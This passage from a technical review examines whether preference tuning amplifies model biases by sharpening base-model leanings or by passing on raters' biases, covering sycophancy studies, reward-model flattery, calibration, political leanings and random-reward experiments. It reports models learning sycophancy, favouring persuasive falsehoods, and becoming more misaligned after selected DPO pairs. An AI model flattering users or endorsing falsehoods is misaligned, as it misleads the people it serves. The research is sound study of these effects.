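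With two levels of clarity, correlated selection can't raise the biased share above 78%, its share among the clear answers, however small β becomes. A direct preference for the biased answer, by contrast, pushes the biased share toward 100% as β shrinks. A preference for typical answers works like the preference for clear ones, except that familiarity is the quality that happens to be more common on one side.

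Replacing the raters presumably wouldn't help, because new raters would also like clear writing. A developer would do better to make sure that the unbiased answers in the comparisons are as well written as the biased ones.

### What human preference data reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried to separate raters' preference for agreement from their preference for other qualities. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression that predicted the raters' choices from all the features together.

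The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model fitted to the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

This is evidence that raters pass their biases on to the model, since the regression holds the other qualities constant, at least as far as GPT-4's labels capture them. At β = 0.1, a 56% chance of winning would turn a 60% leaning into a 94% one.

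Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which generated up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and selected the one rated highest by the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This reduced some kinds of sycophancy, as the selected answers repeated users' factual errors less often and gave in less to users' mistaken suggestions. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' errors and to praise work that users said they liked. The two procedures used different starting models and prompts, so the comparison isn't clean, but it illustrates the risk of treating best-of-N as a stand-in for training. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before the reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

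Another of their tests shows how easily a preference for agreement can be confused with a preference for quality. For 266 common misconceptions, they compared a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception with truthful answers. The Claude 2 preference model preferred the persuasive falsehood to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred the correction, though on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the falsehood 45% of the time. So much of the 95% must have come from a preference for fuller answers over short ones. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

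Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined the question using three datasets and a stricter definition, which counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim didn't deserve it. An AI grader scored how agreeable each answer was. The table shows how often the answer raters preferred was more or less agreeable than the other one. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Equal | More agreeable, ties excluded |
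|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 52.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and they found that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was correct. They therefore doubt the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. Their doubt is reasonable, but at β = 0.1 even the 52.5% in the last row would raise a 60% leaning to 80%, if a reward model learned it accurately and nothing else distinguished the answers.

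The tally doesn't control for clarity or detail, so it can't separate transfer from correlated selection. But the results differ between datasets, so the choice of raters and the task they are given evidently matter. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries.

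This pattern fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people may favour answers matching their own beliefs, which would make the bias strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, and crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody in this work has compared ratings by prompt writers with ratings by other people on the same prompts.

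### Where reward models depart from their raters

The idea that preference tuning passes on raters' biases depends on the reward model reproducing what raters prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for five features of model-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to show more of that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair of original and rewritten answers. The researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and of three commercial language models acting as judges.

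Overall, the preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for list formatting. When people are close to indifferent, however, the majority of three raters is almost random, so even a perfect reward model would often disagree with it. A better guide is how often people and models each chose the rewritten answer. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate, while the commercial judges chose it 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the people in this test didn't have.

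A reward model may learn to favour something its raters don't because of correlations in its training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the four reward models, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. Yet on the rewritten pairs, where little except the jargon changed, the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did. One likely explanation is that better answers in the original data tended to contain more technical terms, and the reward models learned to reward the terms themselves. This is correlated selection with the added step that the reward model learns to reward the correlated feature directly. In the clarity example, the leaning can't rise above its share among the clear answers, but that limit no longer applies once a reward model treats the biased side as a sign of quality.

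Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding rewritten pairs to the training data, with the exaggerated version marked as the worse answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 points to 10. The added pairs are mixed pairs in Shapira and colleagues' sense, chosen so that the two answers differ in little besides the trait.

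### Raters' working conditions and nationality

A preference can also come from the circumstances in which people rate responses. Some variation in ratings is just inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the same appropriate reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Such errors should mostly cancel out over many labels.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the effects of stress or distress might not cancel out across raters. Many raters work for the same contractors under the same conditions, and some may move between comparing chatbot answers and labelling disturbing content. If strain makes them favour emotionally validating answers, their ratings will all shift in the same direction. Suppose that a quarter of the raters are strained and prefer the validating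 answer 60% of the time, while the rest are indifferent. The overall preference is again 52.5%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would not bring it back to 50%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and have no results yet.

Raters' backgrounds might also influence a model's opinions through conversations on unrelated topics. A small, informally published experiment used DPO to train four copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on about 600 preference pairs from raters in one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. The pairs came from everyday, non-political conversations in PRISM. The researchers then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with public opinion in the four countries.

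On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British copies were about 0.02 closer to their own country's opinions than to the other countries', while the Chilean and Mexican copies were 0.03 and 0.02 further from theirs. None of these differences was statistically significant. The American and British copies differed slightly in style (one used more colons and the other more question marks), but a classifier identified which copy wrote a text with only 53% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

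With so few pairs and such a small model, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The mixed-pair argument also predicts this result, because if neither answer in a pair takes a political position, the rater's choice contains no direct information about politics.

That argument has a gap. A network uses the same weights for every topic, so training on one topic can change its behavior on others. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that uses a teacher model to score existing preference pairs by their connection to a chosen trait, then keeps the highest-scoring ones. The selected pairs appear unrelated to the trait, yet DPO on them made several models more sycophantic or more misaligned than they were at the start, and more so than DPO on randomly chosen pairs. The researchers selected those pairs deliberately. Ordinary raters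 would have a similar effect only if their opinions influenced their choices on unrelated questions just as consistently.

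## What can a comparison of base and tuned models show?

Much of the evidence on bias in tuned models comes from testing a model before and after tuning. A single before-and-after result can't show whether tuning sharpened the model's own leaning or passed on its raters' bias. A leaning that rises from 60% to 69% fits power sharpening with γ = 2, which doubles the log-odds from 0.405 to 0.811. A tilt that adds 0.405 to the log-odds fits equally well. At β = 0.1, that tilt needs only 51% of raters to prefer the biased answer. Results on many questions are more useful because the two explanations predict different patterns of change across questions with different starting leanings.

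### Slope and intercept

Suppose a researcher decides in advance which answer to each question counts as biased, then plots that answer's log-odds after tuning against its log-odds before tuning. If the raters prefer the biased answer equally strongly on every question, tuning adds the same amount to each log-odds, and the points lie on a line with a slope of one and an intercept above zero. If tuning only sharpens the model, it multiplies each log-odds by the same factor γ, which is greater than one, and the points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of γ.

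| Biased answers before tuning | After sharpening (γ = 2) | After a tilt of 0.405 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 14% |
| 30% | 16% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% |

No number of samples could separate the explanations on a question that starts at 60%. On a question that starts at 30%, 100 samples would usually be enough, because the predictions differ by 23 points and the sampling error is 4 or 5 points. The most informative questions are therefore those on which the starting model leans against the suspected rater bias.

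Average scores also hide the difference. If half the questions start at 60% and half at 40%, sharpening moves them to 69% and 31%, but the average stays at 50%, as it would if tuning had changed nothing.

Real tuning could combine the two effects. A slope of 1.5 with an intercept of 0.2 also turns 60% into 69%, so a researcher has to estimate both from the whole set of questions. Even then, a slope above one doesn't rule out the raters as the cause, because raters' preference for typical answers produces a slope of 1 + λ/β.

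### Reheating the tuned model

Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds of a one-word choice by T. If tuning only sharpened the model by γ, sampling the tuned model at T = γ should restore the starting distribution on every question. With γ = 2, the 69% in the table returns to 60% and the 16% returns to 30%. After a tilt of 0.405, sampling at T = 2 also returns the first question to 60%, but it moves the second from 39% to 44%, further from its original 30%.

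Raising a tuned model's sampling temperature can't change which answer is most likely, as *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out, so no temperature will undo tuning that changed the model's top answer to a question.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic made an early comparison of calibration in base and tuned models. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Their largest pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. RLHF models made from the same pretrained models looked very badly calibrated, but raising their temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

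A single temperature worked on three evaluations, as we would expect from power sharpening with γ = 2.5, which would turn a 60% leaning into 73%. But Kadavath and colleagues compared the tuned models' probabilities with the right answers, not with the starting models' probabilities, so the result doesn't show that raising the temperature restored the original distribution on each question. They attributed the overconfidence to reinforcement learning, which tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that gets the most reward. Tilting can produce the same overconfidence if the reward favours correct answers that the model already thought likely. They also warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change can't repair.

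They thought the gender-bias results of Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also looked like the effect of a lower temperature. Bai and colleagues reported that the RLHF models' gender biases were very strongly correlated with those of the underlying models. However, a correlation doesn't show the slope, because points on a line are perfectly correlated whether the slope is 1 or 2.5, and whatever the intercept. Bai and colleagues couldn't tell whether these biases persisted because of a limitation of RLHF or of their particular preference data.

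Later work has found limits to this kind of repair. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that RLHF damages calibration to varying degrees. Their method predicts a separate temperature for each token, and they report that it improves calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. If tuning had sharpened every choice by the same γ, varying the temperature from token to token should have helped little.

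Raising the temperature within the ordinary range soon produces nonsense in long outputs. Suppose that at each step a model gives 99.9% of its probability to one sensible word and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over 1,000 nonsense tokens. At a temperature of 1, a 100-word answer has about a 90% chance of containing no nonsense. At 1.4, nonsense takes up about 5% of the probability at each step, and the chance of an answer without nonsense falls below 1%. At 2, half the words would be nonsense. Slocum and colleagues found non-words in their DPO model's stories at 1.4, which is consistent with this example. They consider raising the temperature effective for the next word on a multiple-choice question but not for longer text.

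Reheating word by word can also give a wrong estimate of a leaning, even when the text stays readable. In the earlier example with 100 biased phrasings, squaring the probabilities of whole answers cut the biased share from 60% to about 2%. If the first word commits the model to a side, sampling the sharpened model at T = 2 raises that share only to 13%. Recovering the original 60% would take a temperature that acts on whole answers, as in Soft Preference Learning, but that method sets the temperature during training.

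Matching entropy is a weaker test than matching distributions, because two models can be equally varied and still favour different answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares a base model with a version trained on checkable rewards by raising the trained model's temperature until the two have about the same entropy, which meant going from 0.6 to 0.9 on one set of competition maths problems. This makes the comparison of problem-solving fairer. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) describes an OLMo model for which a temperature of about 1.9 matched the entropy of the training data but did not reproduce the underlying distribution.

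A failed reheating test can also be hard to interpret. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models still preferred confident wording to hedged wording at the maximum temperature. Sharpening could produce that result if the starting models already preferred confident wording, because heating weakens a preference without reversing it. The paper also reports a sign of tilting, since the reward model it examines gave confident phrases an average score of 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. But a researcher can't tell from a reheating test how much of the preference came from that reward without also knowing how often the starting model hedged.

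### What can distort the slope

Raters often share biases with the people who wrote the pretraining text. Their preferences will then correlate with the base model's leanings, and the slope will exceed one without any sharpening. Suppose the raters' log-odds of preferring the biased answer are a tenth of the model's own log-odds on each question. Where the model gives the biased answer 90% of the time, 55.5% of raters prefer it. The share is 51% where the model gives it 60% of the time, and 48% where the model gives it 30% of the time. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the raters' log-odds by ten and adds them to the model's, which doubles the model's log-odds on every question. The line has a slope of two and passes through the origin, as it would if γ were 2, although the whole change came from the raters.

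Adding more questions of the same kind won't solve this problem. The researcher needs the raters' own votes on pairs that differ only in the answer. Questions with strong leanings need the fewest votes, because detecting a 55.5% preference takes about 330 and detecting a 51% preference takes about 10,000. The researcher could also pool votes from many questions instead, and estimate how closely rater preferences follow the model's leanings.

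Noise in the starting measurements has the opposite effect and makes the slope too flat. Sampling the starting model 20 times on a question near 50% gives estimated log-odds with a standard error of about 0.45. If the true log-odds vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fitted slope will be only about 56% of the true one, so sharpening with γ = 2 will show up as a slope of about 1.1.

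Sampling noise also produces a false intercept. If the questions start at an average log-odds of 0.4 and sharpening raises the average to 0.8, a line with a slope of 1.1 needs an intercept of about 0.36 to pass through that point. Pure sharpening would therefore look like a uniform rater preference. Taking 200 samples per question would raise the fitted slope to about 1.85. A researcher can also sample the starting model twice and plot one batch against the other. Without noise, the slope of that line should be one, so the measured slope shows how much to correct the main estimate. Reading option probabilities directly from the model, where possible, avoids sampling noise.

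Another complication is that several kinds of training usually separate a base model from its finished version. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed Olmo 3 7B through these stages. They asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender, and a separate model then classified the gender of each main character. They give the odds of a female character relative to the base model:

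| Stage | Odds relative to the base model | Log-odds added at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 3.14 | 0.13 |

Almost three quarters of the shift came before DPO. Someone comparing only the base and finished models would have attributed the whole change of 1.14 to preference tuning, but DPO accounted for only 0.18 of it. At β = 0.1, a majority of about 50.5% of raters could have produced the 0.18 change.

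The fine-tuning data doesn't obviously explain the early shift. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Part of the shift may come from the prompts, because the base model got a first-person description ending in the opening of a story to complete, while the tuned versions got an instruction to write a story. The fine-tuned and DPO versions got the same instruction, so comparing them avoids this problem.

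A single odds ratio for each stage measures a shift shared by all the occupations, or a change in intercept. It doesn't show whether the slope also changed. Still, sharpening alone should have made the occupations that the base model gave mostly to men even more male. Gadhia and colleagues instead report that female characters became more common across occupations, while the base model's stereotypes persisted.

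### Survey opinions

Santurkar and colleagues collected almost what the test needs. They read the probability of each survey answer directly from the models, so they avoided sampling noise. They then reduced the results to a measure of how closely each model's answers matched those of different groups of people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores of OpenAI's untuned davinci and its tuned text-davinci-003 were:

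| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched every group less well than the base model did, but its similarity to very conservative people fell twice as much as its similarity to liberals, and it went from matching the poorest group better than the richest to matching the richest better. This looks like the influence of OpenAI's crowdworkers, but sharpening alone can also change which groups a model matches best. Suppose a model answers yes to a question 55% of the time, as one group does, while 90% of another group answers yes. If sharpening raises the model's rate to 95%, the model goes from matching the first group exactly to nearly matching the second. Similarity scores therefore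 can't show whether raters or sharpening caused the change, though the option probabilities behind them might.

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether text-davinci-003 had adopted the most common opinion of a group. In a step similar to reheating in reverse, they applied a low temperature to each group's distribution of answers before comparing it with the model's. The model matched liberals and moderates, but this doesn't show which way it leaned before tuning. Its leaning also varied by topic. On religion, it aligned most closely with conservatives, which we would not expect if raters uniformly preferred liberal answers.

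Tuning on human feedback doesn't always have such effects. A tuned model from another developer, AI21 Labs, answered much like the untuned models, and it matched liberals about as closely as its apparent predecessor did (0.788 against 0.786). The difference from the other company's results may be due to different raters, less intensive training or a different method, but neither company published enough to tell.

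### Racial associations in Llama 3

*Aligning to What?* controls the training itself, so the starting model is known. The researchers used the same preference data for DPO and the two related methods, ORPO and RLOO. To measure bias, they gave the model a tweet in African American English or in Standard American English, followed by words such as "He is", and recorded the probability of various trait words. The association score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A positive score means that the model links the trait more strongly with African American English. The averages were:

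| Traits | Llama 3 | DPO | ORPO | RLOO | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.353 | 0.551 | 0.606 | 0.426 | 0.152 |
| Neutral | −0.025 | −0.031 | 0.070 | 0.003 | −0.146 |
| Favourable | 0.230 | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.281 | −0.029 |

A line fitted to the three DPO averages has a slope of about 1.5 and an intercept near zero, as expected from sharpening. But the score for unfavourable traits rose by 56% and the score for favourable ones by only 3%, whereas sharpening should have raised both by about the same proportion. The slopes for ORPO and RLOO are about 1.4 and 1.1, and the slope for Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own tuned version, is about 0.7. Each slope comes from only three averages, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

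The intercept is harder to interpret here than in a two-way choice. A trait word's probability depends on how much probability all the other words take up, and tuning can change that total differently for the two dialects. All the scores would then shift together, even if raters had no preference involving dialect.

When the team fine-tuned the model before applying DPO, the scores on tweets with matching meanings changed by 0.053 on average, with a spread of 0.005. A slope other than one would produce a spread in the changes, while a uniform shift would not. If the original scores varied across traits by about 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.005 would put the slope within about 0.03 of one, so there would be almost no sharpening. But the paper calls this figure a standard deviation in one place and a variance in another, and if it is a variance, the slope could be as high as 1.35. The team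 also trained only a small set of added weights, so tuning the whole network might move the associations further.

### Partisan leanings in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found something close to the opposite of sharpening. She gave 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and scored the models' internal states with a classifier trained to tell Republican from Democratic politicians' tweets. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.235, while the tuned model's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Given those standard deviations, a line fitted to predict the tuned scores from the base scores can have a slope of at most 0.3.

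These scores, however, describe the network's state while it processes the prompt, not the log-odds of its taking each side. Tam trained the classifier on the tuned model, and she warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan positions. The tuned model's average score of 0.169 fell on the Republican side although its answers were neutral, which she attributes partly to a feature that responds to formal, list-like writing. Because Meta used both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the comparison also can't show which of them caused the compression.

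The written answers are easier to interpret. The base model continued the sentence about abortion with "a right, not a privilege", while the tuned model called it a complex topic and listed arguments on both sides. Many earlier studies found that tuned models lean left. Tam suggests this may be an artefact of the studies' multiple-choice questions, where a model can't give a balanced answer.

The two formats measure different things, so calling the result an artefact goes too far. Suppose tuning changes a model's answers from 57% left-wing, 38% right-wing and 5% balanced to 4%, 1% and 95%. Open-ended answers would show that the model had become neutral. A forced choice would show its left-wing leaning growing from 60% to 80%, provided that it chose between the sides in the same proportions as in its open-ended answers. Both results would be correct, and either sharpening or the raters could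 have caused the change in the odds between the two sides. Measuring those odds from open-ended text would require many samples, since only about 50 of every 1,000 answers from this tuned model would take a side.

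## Which training experiments can separate the two explanations?

A finished model differs from its base model in its fine-tuning data, its raters and its training method. An experimenter who chooses the preference labels can change only those labels. If a leaning still grows in the same direction when the labels are reversed, the labels didn't cause the growth.

### Labels set one way, then reversed

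Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came closest to this test in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of the sampled conversations on contested topics took no side. Alpaca contains answers by text-davinci-003, and 67% of the sampled answers supported the position in question. They then applied three kinds of preference tuning: PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual algorithm for RLHF), DPO, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy.

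To measure stances, the researchers drew five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Fine-tuning changed the stances quickly. On immigration, fine-tuning Llama 3B on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, while fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised its share of supporting answers by 15.

Ordinary preference data had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues report nine results for UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, covering three methods and three topics, in which the supporting share rose by 1 to 27 points. They call these changes minimal and attribute this to the data, because the winning and losing answers in such datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style. With so few mixed pairs, the labels contain little information about stance.

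The neutral share fell in all nine results, by 5 to 24 points. Sharpening should have raised that share wherever neutral answers were already the majority. In a later experiment reported in the paper's appendix, the neutral share of the Llama 3B model fine-tuned on WildChat fell by 86 points on abortion and 51 on immigration, so neutral answers must have started as the majority on both topics. On climate change, the largest fall was 41 points, which is too small to show whether they were the majority.

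The table of nine results doesn't name its starting model, though the text around it discusses the WildChat version of Llama 3B. If that was the model, the falls on abortion and immigration count against sharpening. If it was an Alpaca model instead, support may have been the leading stance, and its growth under PPO and SimPO would fit sharpening. DPO's results still wouldn't fit, because on immigration it raised opposition by 10 points and support by 2, and sharpening can't raise a smaller share by more points than a larger one. However, these shares are averages over 50 questions, and sharpening acts on each question separately, so a firm test needs the figures for each question.

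Correlated selection is a plausible cause of the fall in the neutral share. Of the 500 neutral WildChat conversations the team examined, 62% were refusals to take up the question. UltraFeedback's raters score answers partly on helpfulness, and if they mark down refusals, they will shrink the neutral share even if they have no opinion on immigration.

To give the labels more information about stance, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Every label favoured the supporting answer in one condition and the opposing answer in the other. The table shows, in percentage points, how DPO changed the WildChat version of Llama 3B.

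| Topic | Labels favour | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | support | +84 | −86 | +2 |
| Abortion | opposition | −5 | −85 | +90 |
| Immigration | support | +53 | −51 | −2 |
| Immigration | opposition | −6 | −40 | +46 |
| Climate action | support | +44 | −41 | −2 |
| Climate action | opposition | −40 | −17 | +57 |

The main text describes the 46 points on immigration as a change in support, but the appendix lists them under opposition, the side those labels favoured.

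Bhatia and colleagues conclude, in line with sharpening, that DPO amplifies a stance the model already holds and moves the model only partway when the labels oppose that stance. Their figures fit tilting better. The model's most common stance on abortion was neutral, and DPO almost eliminated it under both sets of labels. Averaged over all 11 topics, labels favouring opposition raised opposition by 49 points and labels favouring support raised support by 42, so this model moved at least as far towards opposition as towards support.

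The WildChat version of Qwen 3 4B did show the asymmetry, with opposition rising by 23 points on average and support by 44. A tilt alone can produce that, because adding 2 to the log-odds raises a stance at 30% by 46 points, to 76%, but raises one at 5% by only 23 points, to 28%.

The partial movement also shows that training stopped before DPO reached its exact solution. Every label favoured the same side, so the exact solution would give it all the probability, whichever way the model leaned at first.

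PPO barely moved the same Llama model, changing no share by more than 14 points on any topic. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and found larger changes when they weakened it. But their learning rate for PPO was a twentieth of the rate for DPO, so the model may simply have learned less from PPO. PPO also produced much larger changes from an Alpaca starting point, where opposing labels raised opposition by an average of 36 points and supporting labels raised support by only 5. If PPO had sharpened the model's existing lean towards support, support should have risen more than opposition. However, the appendix lists identical changes for the Llama and Qwen versions, so one set must be a mistake.

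They also write that a smaller β in DPO keeps the model closer to the reference policy, but their formula implies the opposite. Both could be true in practice, because a small β also slows DPO's learning, as Kruzhilov found.

The experiment shows that labels can push a model's leaning in either direction during real training, as the choice of reward did in Shapira and colleagues' best-of-N test. It doesn't show what DPO does when the labels favour neither side, because every label favoured one side. Neutral answers, the model's most common response, also never appeared in the training pairs, so the labels didn't determine what happened to them.

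### Random rewards

An experimenter can replace each rater's choice with a coin toss to see what preference tuning does without any preference information. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) includes a control of this kind, in which the researchers shuffled the labels in their moral-judgement data and repeated the training. They ran this control on their own method but not on the DPO model they used for comparison.

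Most of the evidence on random rewards comes from mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to a problem and makes each more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. The model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, when rewards were assigned at random, and 29.1 points when it was trained with true rewards.

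*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. According to the paper, clipping can amplify behaviours that were already likely after pretraining, even if the rewards are uninformative. This is the closest published argument to the sharpening explanation. In the simple two-answer model of policy gradient, the effects of random rewards cancel on average, but clipping could stop them from cancelling.

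In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on a 2025 competition. They also describe an experiment in which another Qwen model learned nothing when the researchers flipped half of the rewards.

One rival explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen trained on newly generated calculation problems improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the gains to a circuit in the network's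 middle and later layers that retrieves memorised solutions.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account. It reports that its training data doesn't overlap with the sources Qwen's developers list, and that it found gains in other model families. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's outputs, and that stronger models benefit because more of their answers rewarded at random are correct. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the effect depends on which prompts the training uses.

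*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the starting model with a cleaner design. It used two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun adding more specialised data. Each version wrote a set of answers to arithmetic problems, and the team gave the answers random rewards. The team then trained each version on each set, so that both learned from the same answers and rewards, and repeated each combination 16 times.

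| Answers written by | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The same training signal therefore had very different effects on two versions of one model. Mao and colleagues also tried replacing the arithmetic questions with random tokens. A still later version of the model started at 20.5% and reached up to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without it. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but the prompts still direct the training towards a particular kind of output.

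None of these gains is bias amplification. A model that becomes more accurate has changed which answers it gives, and may have learned to follow the answer format or to use knowledge it already had. When a model leans 60% one way on a question of opinion, there is no correct answer to recover, and the researchers didn't test any such questions. The maths results are a reason to run a random-label control on opinion questions, but we can't predict its result from them.

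Mao and colleagues also prove that if the rewards are independent of the answers, replacing the answer key with any other key leaves the probability of every possible training run unchanged. The same reasoning applies to rater bias. If coin tosses supply the labels, replacing the raters with people of the opposite opinion changes nothing, so the raters can't be the cause of any average shift that follows.

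### Training a model to sharpen itself

An experiment also needs a case where sharpening is certain to occur, to check that its measurements can detect it. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained models on sharpening objectives directly. In one version, the reward for an answer was its log-probability under the starting model, with no KL penalty, so the best policy always gives the most likely answer. In another, there was no reward, and the KL penalty kept the model close to a power-sharpened copy of the starting model, so the best policy is power sharpening with a γ that the experimenter chooses.

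Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the log-probability reward raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.3% to a peak of 63.5%, but accuracy then fell to 19.6% by the end of training. Training with the reward for correct answers produced an accuracy of 66.9%.

The collapse happened even though optimisation was working. In a similar run with a larger Qwen model, the training reward rose steadily while the answers became shorter and less varied. Longer texts are less probable, so the most likely complete answers tend to be very short. When the team trained on answers of a fixed length, ignoring the marker that ends a text, the smaller model finished at 60.0% instead of 19.6%.

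In a test of bias, sharpening complete answers can therefore strengthen whichever side has the shorter ones, even if the model gives them less often. A 20-token refusal would become more likely relative to a 200-token argument regardless of the model's opinion, so the control should use one-word answers or answers of equal length. Mittal and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show how the objective affects social or political leanings.

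### A fuller design

The experiment needs a fine-tuned model to serve as the reference policy and about 100 two-sided questions on which its leanings range from 20% to 80%. The researchers decide in advance which side of each question counts as biased. They record the share of answers that take neither side separately, since Bhatia and colleagues' neutral shares moved so much, and calculate the leaning from the remaining answers. They then train copies of the model in six ways:

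- True labels: ordinary preference tuning on the raters' choices.
- Reversed labels: the same pairs with the winner and loser exchanged wherever the two answers take different sides. Reversing every label would also teach the model to write badly.
- Random labels: the same prompts and answers, with a coin toss deciding each winner.
- Matched pairs: true labels on pairs whose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and equally well written, but take opposite sides.
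- A reward of λ·ln π_ref, with λ equal to β. This is the positive control, and its exact solution is power sharpening with γ = 2. Using ln π_ref itself as the reward would give a γ of 11 at β = 0.1, which would push almost every question to its limit.
- Crossed raters and models: two pools of raters with opposite measured preferences, each used to tune two starting models that lean opposite ways.

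The table gives the slope and intercept of the before-and-after line that each of the three causes would produce if it acted alone. The last column covers typicality preference.

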